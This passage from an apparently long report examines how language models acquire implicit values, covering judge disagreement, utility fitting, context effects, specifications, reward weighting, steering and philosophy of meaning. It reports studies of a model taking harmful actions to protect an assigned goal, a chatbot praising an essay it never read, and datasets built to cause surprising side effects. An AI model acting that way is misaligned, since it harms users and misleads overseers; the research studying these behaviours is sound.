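However, the judges often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If one judge's objection was enough to flag an answer, the share of highly divisive cases in which all five models failed rose from 9.7% to 49.4%.

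In one disputed case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the OpenAI model supplied one that covered other topics accurately. o3 rated the curriculum compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it inaccurate because it left out established theories. Zhang and colleagues reasonably treat such disputes as evidence that the wording is open to interpretation, but the judges' trained values could also have influenced how they read it.

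A gap in a specification explains why models can differ, but not what each one will do. If the specification doesn't cover whether to give a student the code, something else must lead one model to teach the student and another to provide the code. That could be the base model, the fine-tuning examples, the preference data or a principle elsewhere in the specification.

Outsiders can't separate these remaining causes. Claude and Gemini differ in base model, data and specification all at once. Two OpenAI models come from the same company, but outsiders don't know how much pretraining or post-training data they share. A developer could separate the causes by training one base model under two specifications, or two base models on the same data. The experiment with Llama and Gemma reward models took the second approach, but it doesn't show how much inherited leanings contributed to the differences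 among these twelve models.

### Utilities fitted to choices

A ranking shows the order of a model's values but not how much of one the model would give up for another. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) estimated these trade-offs with utilities, numbers that are higher for outcomes a model prefers. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, showing each pair in both orders.

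They used a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. If x has a utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. If both variances are 2, it falls to about 69%. Unlike the Bradley-Terry formula, this one can therefore represent a model whose choices are more erratic for some outcomes than for others.

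The utilities predicted the choices better in larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. These models also chose their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

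They also found that larger models' utilities were more alike, which they tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. This is compatible with models disagreeing on tens of thousands of scenarios, because Zhang and colleagues selected their scenarios for disagreement, while a list of 500 varied outcomes probably contains many easy comparisons. Models that disagree about a student's homework can still agree that a human life matters more than a parrot.

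The most controversial results concern exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N units of a good, such as N lives saved in a country, with the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

and looked for the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The logarithm makes such rates sensitive to small errors. With a = 1, one Japanese life equals ten American lives if b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Reducing that gap by 0.9 lowers the rate from ten to about four.

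Khan and colleagues cast doubt on these rates by adding a neutral option in their re-examination. GPT-4o valued lives from different countries equally when it had this option, but again ranked them by country when the option was removed. The ranking might still reflect a real tendency that appears only when a model has to choose, but it is not evidence that GPT-4o would favour one country when it could treat them equally. Similarly, *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites a finding that models shift from protective towards personal values once they no longer face a binary choice.

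Another criticism is that a utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without predicting new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned 100 of the original outcomes into "ladders" of seven versions, from least to most desirable. One ladder runs from a person feeling a flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling the most intense happiness of their life. The models compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model should prefer strong happiness to a given alternative at least as often as it prefers mild happiness to that alternative.

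According to MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?* website, models correctly ranked two versions of the same option, such as mild and ordinary happiness, 97.3% of the time. But when the versions were compared with a fixed alternative, the models' preference for the option rose without a dip as it improved in only 59.5% of cases. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, for instance, chose ordinary human happiness over saving an alligator less often than it chose mild happiness. Larger models did not consistently do better. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4's preferences rose without a dip in 41.3% of cases, compared with 54.1% for the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.6% and 74.3%.

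The test is strict because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure, and a nearly indifferent model could easily produce one by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and got the highest score, 80.1%, so familiarity with its own wording may have helped. Still, the results are hard to explain if models have precise utilities. A model can have few cycles on one list of outcomes and still create new ones when someone changes a single detail.

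The Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Utility Engineering* researchers work, now publishes a dashboard of rankings for newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The center still uses paired choices and asks each question in both orders, which cancels any preference for the first or second option but doesn't address the objections about neutrality or small changes in the outcomes.

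### How far a ranking depends on the question

Models seem to have a fairly stable order of broad priorities, but the order of closely matched values depends on the context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same paired choices with no context, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the order of the broad categories mostly stayed the same. The order within categories changed substantially, and exchange rates between outcomes typically shifted by a factor of about 2.5.

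Researchers asked five models to compare countries on traits such as which has "better vibes". Changing the context altered the rankings significantly in 37% of tests. With the plain prompt, all five models favoured richer countries more than they did on average across prompts. A ranking from a bare question may therefore reflect one end of a model's range rather than its average.

A model's ranking of values partly carries over to longer conversations. Hua and colleagues had an automated auditor talk to four models about 20 pairs of values, and the models usually favored the value with the higher score. The size of the gap between scores affected how well they predicted the conversations. Grok 4 scored dramatic craft 7.10 higher than narrative restraint, which corresponds to a win probability above 99%. For GPT-4.1 mini, the gap was 1.73, a win probability of about 85%, and the rankings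 predicted its conversations less well. The scores also predicted differences between some pairs of models but not others.

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, compared measurement methods on 5,144 situations and found that a model's value profile carried over fairly well from ratings to forced choices, but less well to free-form answers. They conclude that the evidence doesn't support a single value identity independent of the measurement method. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gives more support to that idea, describing a "crystallized value core" in advanced models based on survey questions. But it also says that one fixed list of numbers can't describe a model's values accurately.

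The format can change how often a value wins while largely preserving the order of cases. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied conflicts in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the only model they tested, must either do harm or give up a goal. They used separate comparisons to score 14 goals for importance and 18 harms for severity. A formula that added a term for the goal's importance and subtracted one for the harm's severity explained 56% of the variation in held-out conflicts.

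They then presented 94 of the conflicts in other formats:

| Format | Harmful choice or action |
|---|---|
| Fictional scenario, choice between two labels | 37.5% |
| Same scenario, next action described in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Same scenario, action taken through a software tool | 73.8% |
| Simulated mailbox, harmful option stated | 45.3% |
| Simulated mailbox, harmful option must be inferred | 25.4% |
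| Simulated mailbox, facts must also be found | 2.8% |

Adding a fictional scenario to a short forced choice made refusal more likely overall, but the conflicts stayed in roughly the same order of risk (rank correlation 0.69). A short test could therefore give some indication of which conflicts are most likely to end in harm, but it would be a poor guide to how often harm occurs.

Part of the difference comes from runs in which the model never decides. Jaipersaud and Creager separate the two with a simple identity:

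harmful rate = share of responses that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

The overall harm rate is the share of runs that reached a decision multiplied by the share of those that ended in harm. It is 0.917 × 0.521, or 47.8%, for the sentence format and 0.869 × 0.849, or 73.8%, for the tool format. With the tool format, the model reached a decision slightly less often but chose harm much more often when it did. In the hardest mailbox, 84% of runs ended without a decision, so the overall harm rate was only 2.8%, even though about one in six of the runs that did reach a decision ended in harm.

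## How trained values differ from stated intentions

A user can ask a model to put an old person's safety before her autonomy, an operator can write the same instruction in the system prompt, and a developer can include it in the specification that guides training. A model may also favour safety when nobody has written anything of the kind. The replies could be identical, but the cases differ in who can see the aim, how it can change and who is responsible for it.

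| Source of the value | Who can read it | How it acts on the output | How to change it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | The user | As text in the conversation | Rewrite the request | The user, for what they asked |
| System prompt | The operator, but usually not the user | As text at the start of every conversation | Edit the prompt | The operator |
| Specification | Anyone, if the developer publishes it | Mainly through training data and rewards | Edit the text, then train again | The developer |
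| Trained value that nobody stated | Nobody, though researchers can infer it from outputs | Through the model's parameters | Train again, or outweigh it with an instruction | Open to dispute |

Requests and system prompts are both part of the model's input, so they change the probabilities of the next tokens without changing the model's parameters.

Trained values and stated intentions can also conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for such cases, which gives every policy and instruction a level of authority. Under the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, the model should obey users and developers (the companies that build products on the model) except in specific categories, such as requests for self-harm instructions (OpenAI, 2025).

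System prompts are in ordinary language, so in principle anyone could read and criticise them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views, points out that people seldom can, because they lack access to the prompts. Operators also seem to write and revise prompts without much systematic testing. Within one week, xAI changed the prompt of its model Grok several times, adding and removing instructions about political neutrality. Changing a trained value that quickly would be very difficult.

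### From a specification to a habit

A specification affects most replies only indirectly, through training, although it can look like a long system prompt. Anthropic used Claude's constitution to produce and rank training examples, which influenced how Claude later answers a question about, say, a care home. Askell and colleagues released the constitution for anyone to use for any purpose, but the person asking that question sees only the reply.

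Anthropic traces its use of a constitution in training back to Constitutional AI, a method it has applied since 2023, and now gives the constitution a more central role. When Anthropic trained a base model on machine-written documents, some about who Claude is, it then added a small set of conversations only to adapt the model to the chat format. Any new behaviours were meant to come from the documents.

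OpenAI says it is training its models to align with the Model Spec's principles, and that the public version may omit some details but is consistent with the behaviour it intends. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI also acknowledges that its goals are too broad to dictate specific actions when those goals conflict.

The values a developer writes into a specification are still implicit to someone who sees only the model's reply. Anthropic's staff can point to the passage in Claude's constitution about respecting people's decisions, but a daughter who asks about her mother sees only an answer that begins with her mother's wishes. Even if she looks up the constitution, she can't tell whether the emphasis came from that passage or from web forums in the training data. The constitution also leaves some conflicts unresolved, and training may fail to teach the parts that are clear.

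### Written principles as rewards

A principle can even change direction on its way into a reward. For *From Constitutions to Control*, researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution into 329 behaviours that a model could score separately, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They used the 89 that mattered for their tests and calculated the reward as a weighted sum:

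reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

Each *s* is a response's score for one behaviour, and each *w* is the weight on that behaviour. The constitution doesn't contain these weights, so the researchers estimated them from how three models, guided by the constitution, ranked responses.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Yet the same principle produced a positive fitted weight on sycophancy for Gemma 3 12B, a weight close to zero for Qwen3 14B and a negative one for GPT-OSS 20B. If two pieces of feedback differed only in flattery and scored 2 and 0 for sycophancy, a weight of +0.1 would put the flattering one 0.2 points ahead, while a weight of −0.5 would put it 1 point behind.

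Because the weight was visible, the researchers could correct it before using the reward to select responses for fine-tuning. To test this, they asked each model to rate the same text after the user had claimed to like it or to dislike it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy brought the two ratings closer together in all three models. The training texts were poems and mathematical solutions, but the effect extended to arguments.

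The same method shifted the models' political lean. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering it on liberal ones made all three models' answers more conservative, even on topics absent from the training. Their positions varied about as widely as those of existing models. Raising the weight on helpfulness, however, also made responses more harmful. Someone still has to decide how much harm to accept for a gain in helpfulness, and writing the reward as a formula only makes that decision easier to see.

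The experiments used fine-tuning on selected responses and did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model might learn to exploit errors in the scores. Any behaviour missing from the list is also not directly controlled.

### How far instructions override trained values

A short instruction can sometimes completely override a model's trained ranking of values. Zhang and colleagues found this in their comparison of questionnaire answers with advice, when their instruction called one value the supreme principle. They also assigned roles to all ten models. For a dilemma about a government plan for total surveillance to prevent terrorism, the model answered neutrally, then argued as a security official and as a civil-rights activist.

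In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the role favoured it, lowest when the role opposed it, and in between when the model had no role. The average gap between opposing roles was 2.46 points on a scale from 1 to 6. The gap was smallest for security (1.58) and largest for power (3.20).

These prompts tell the model to argue a side, so they show that it can follow instructions but reveal less about what it would favour if given a choice. Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly in another experiment, in which they invited models to praise or criticise each value and used GPT-4o to score the replies from −2 (critical) to +2 (approving). Even when asked to affirm power and conformity, the models averaged slightly below zero. When invited to criticise, they still averaged +0.57 for self-direction and +0.79 for universalism, while scores for six other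 values, including tradition and achievement, fell below zero in every model. A model that readily argues for power when assigned that role may therefore still write about it without enthusiasm in other replies.

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) measured how far instructions shift a value, as well as whether they change its order. They gave ten models 500 prompts and asked them to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects one of 32 values. A judging model then ranked each answer among reference texts with known scores from −10 to 10. The researchers chose ranking over direct ratings because different models disagreed less often about whether the same text supported or opposed a value (29% of cases with ranking, 48% with direct ratings).

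They defined the effect of an instruction as

steering gain = score with the instruction − score without it

Microsoft's Phi-4 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet had the smallest gains, especially when they were instructed to reject a value. Their scores for benevolence and universalism stayed close to the default even when the prompt called for strong rejection. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved furthest in both directions, and GPT-4.1 was among the four in between.

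The result also depended on the value. Conformity barely moved in either direction. Hedonism rose on request but was hard to lower, while security started so high that it could fall further than it could rise. When a prompt set targets for five values at once, the one with the strongest positive target dominated. When a prompt told the model to reject a value, the model usually expressed that value less strongly without opposing it.

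Claude looks hard to steer here, although Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed all ten of Zhang and colleagues' tests of order. Both findings can hold because the versions differ and a small shift is enough to produce the right order. Kim and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B as the judge and also tested it as one of their ten models, which could have affected Gemma's result.

In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025), naming the desired value in the prompt raised a score for value-aligned replies from 0.57 to 0.83. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), however, argues that post-training makes models more like one educated, accommodating assistant, and that this default often persists when a user wants something else. The review *Prompt Governance?* (2026) finds that system-level instructions can reduce unsafe outputs and settle some conflicts between values, but that stating a value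 does not guarantee that a model will act on it.

### Side effects of inducing a value

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, directly compared instructions with training. They chose 15 values, from empathy and honesty to deception. For each value, they took pairs of responses from four preference datasets, using pairs where only one response expressed the value. If raters had rejected that response, the researchers swapped the labels so that training always rewarded the value. They then trained a separate copy of each of the eight models for every value, using direct preference optimization (DPO).

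Each copy then answered 6,360 prompts on political issues from IssueBench. A language model listed the values in the replies. The table gives the percentage of replies that expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values, for five of the eight models.

| Model | No intervention | System prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base model | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| OLMo 2, after supervised fine-tuning | 2.8% | 25.5% | 4.1% | 30.9% |
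| OLMo 2, after all post-training | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1, after all post-training | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| Mistral NeMo, after all post-training | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

The base model did not follow the system prompt because it had not yet learned to follow instructions. In the finished models, a system prompt had far more effect than the extra training. Models learn to follow stated aims during post-training, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 differed greatly in how much they had learned to do so.

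The training had a small effect partly because it was fairly light. It adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and some values had few examples. With a setting that let the models move further from their starting points, the share of replies expressing honesty rose from 25% to 59% when the researchers combined training with a prompt. The table therefore doesn't show that prompts are always stronger than training.

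Inducing one value also made models express others. Models trained and prompted for creativity expressed innovation more often, and those trained and prompted for justice expressed fairness more often. All 15 values, even those such as legality that have no obvious connection with warmth, led models to express more empathy and validate the user more. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these changes.

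Refusals of harmful requests also changed, becoming more common with empathy, honesty and legality, and less common with violence and deception. Creativity reduced them more than violence and deception did, although few people would consider it dangerous. Arora and colleagues measured refusals and warmth with training and prompt combined, so these results don't show whether training or the prompt caused the side effects.

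The labels used for the training data were also imperfect. Human annotators confirmed the target value in about 77% of the examples they checked, but in only 38% of the empathy examples, perhaps because they expect every chatbot to sound empathetic. Reading the data more carefully may not be enough to anticipate side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 automatically produced datasets that look ordinary but are meant to have effects that surprise human reviewers.

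### Grok and Arya

A model's output can also differ from what its owner intended. Gab presumably did not build Arya to argue for the left, yet half of Arya's answers in the Washington Post's test gave only left-leaning arguments. The same was true of 40% of Grok's answers, although xAI has at times put instructions about political neutrality into Grok's prompt. Grok was also the least neutral model in the Swedish study.

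These results don't prove that the companies' instructions failed. The tests may not have used the prompts that the companies' own customers get, and the Post's word limit may have exaggerated any lean. A lean from pretraining text could also survive an owner's efforts to remove it, particularly if someone else trained the original model. Either way, the owner's politics are a poor guide to a model's answers. A reader who assumed that Arya leaned right would have misjudged half of its answers in that test.

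### Whether text can express a value that nobody meant

When a person writes "your mother should move", we normally take it to express their judgement. When a language model produces the same sentence, it isn't clear that it expresses any judgement. Some philosophers even deny that the model's sentence means anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models' outputs have no literal meaning, because words have one only if the speaker has certain intentions, and language models can't plausibly have them. In one of their examples, Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone who hears her assumes she means the cricket bat. Most people would still call her statement false, which suggests that her intention determines what she said even when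 listeners have a better interpretation.

The meaning of many words depends on the speaker's intention in a similar way. "Malik is quite tall" may be true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if the comparison is with adults. Hattiangadi and Schoubye include modal words, such as "should", in this group. "Your mother should move" could mean that she should move for her safety, or that she should move given what she herself wants. On their account, nothing about the model determines which meaning applies, though the user's question might.

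They extend the argument to all words, because any sound or mark could have followed a different convention. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain, and a speaker's intention determines which variety of English they are using. They still accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's output. If the argument is right, a model's reply about a care home only seems to express a value, and the reader supplies the meaning.

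Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that models are not plausible sources of mental content but denies that this makes their words meaningless. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand has not used language, but he argues that a model's case is different because its words belong to an existing linguistic system. On one theory he applies, from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a model can use a name meaningfully even though it can't help establish the practice of using that name. By the same reasoning, "care home" in a reply would refer to care homes because English speakers use the words that way, whether or not the model intends anything.

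The dispute is partly about how far a speaker can rely on other people to fix what her words mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that if Sita repeats a remark about a bat without knowing which kind of bat the first speaker meant, that speaker's intention fixes the meaning of her report. They think such cases are rare, however, and a newly composed reply about somebody's mother has no single earlier speaker whose intention could fix its meaning. Grindrod's account doesn't need such a speaker because the whole community sustains the meaning.

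Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, distinguish whether a chatbot's text has meaning from whether the chatbot means anything by it. They set a low standard for the text to have meaning, one that doesn't require a mind, and leave the second question open. Even people sometimes say or write something other than what they intended.

In Stone and Stojnić's main example, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a literary agent. She sent a link to an essay, and ChatGPT called it "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it. "Stunning" normally expresses the speaker's own taste, but nobody had exercised any taste here. Recognising that the word has its ordinary meaning doesn't endorse the reply. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can criticise the reply as flattery only if the word has that meaning.

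This is the most useful of the three accounts for implicit values, because it explains how a sentence can carry an evaluation that nobody made. But much of what this report calls a value doesn't depend on the debate. A model that puts safety first in 90 out of 100 replies has a measurable tendency, even if each reply is strictly meaningless. The effect on families depends on how they interpret the words. The order of the points and what is left out can also influence them, though neither is part of what any sentence means.

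### Who answers for a trained value

None of these accounts gives a reason to say that the model holds the value in the way a person would. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the model has the necessary intentions, while Grindrod, like Stone and Stojnić, defends the meaning of the words without relying on those intentions. It is safest to attribute a value to a model as a description of what it tends to write.

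The people behind the training had intentions, but about other things. A web author who praised independence was writing about a different mother, for different readers. On Grindrod's view, that author helped sustain the language that gives the reply its meaning, but that doesn't make the author the reply's speaker. A rater who chose a warm response may have had no opinion about its advice. A developer who wrote "respect people's decisions" did mean to promote autonomy, but never wrote or approved this reply.

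Someone can be responsible for what a model says even if nobody intended it. A car manufacturer, for example, can be responsible for faulty brakes that nobody designed to fail, because it chose the parts and could have tested them. Similarly, a model's developer selects the data and rewards, can compare versions from different training stages, and is the only one who can retrain a closed model. Raters, by contrast, see one pair of responses at a time, and web authors usually don't know which models used their work. An operator chooses which model to offer and can test it on likely questions, so it shares some of the responsibility even if its system prompt doesn't mention the subject.

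Laws may cover only the values that developers intend. The clause on developers in the US order on "woke AI", for example, covers only intentional judgements, so it gives developers little reason to look for a bias that nobody chose.

Readers can correct for a stated intention more easily than for a trained value. A daughter reading a care-home company's brochure knows its purpose, so she can assume that it plays up the benefits of moving and look elsewhere for the drawbacks. She could treat the company's chatbot the same way if the company published its system prompt. If a value came from training, she has no such statement to go by. General suspicion doesn't help much, because she needs to know which way a reply leans to correct for it, and she can't tell whether a reply puts safety first because of her mother's situation or because of the model's training. She can ask the model to argue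 for her mother's independence, and it will probably do so, but she first has to notice that the reply left it out.
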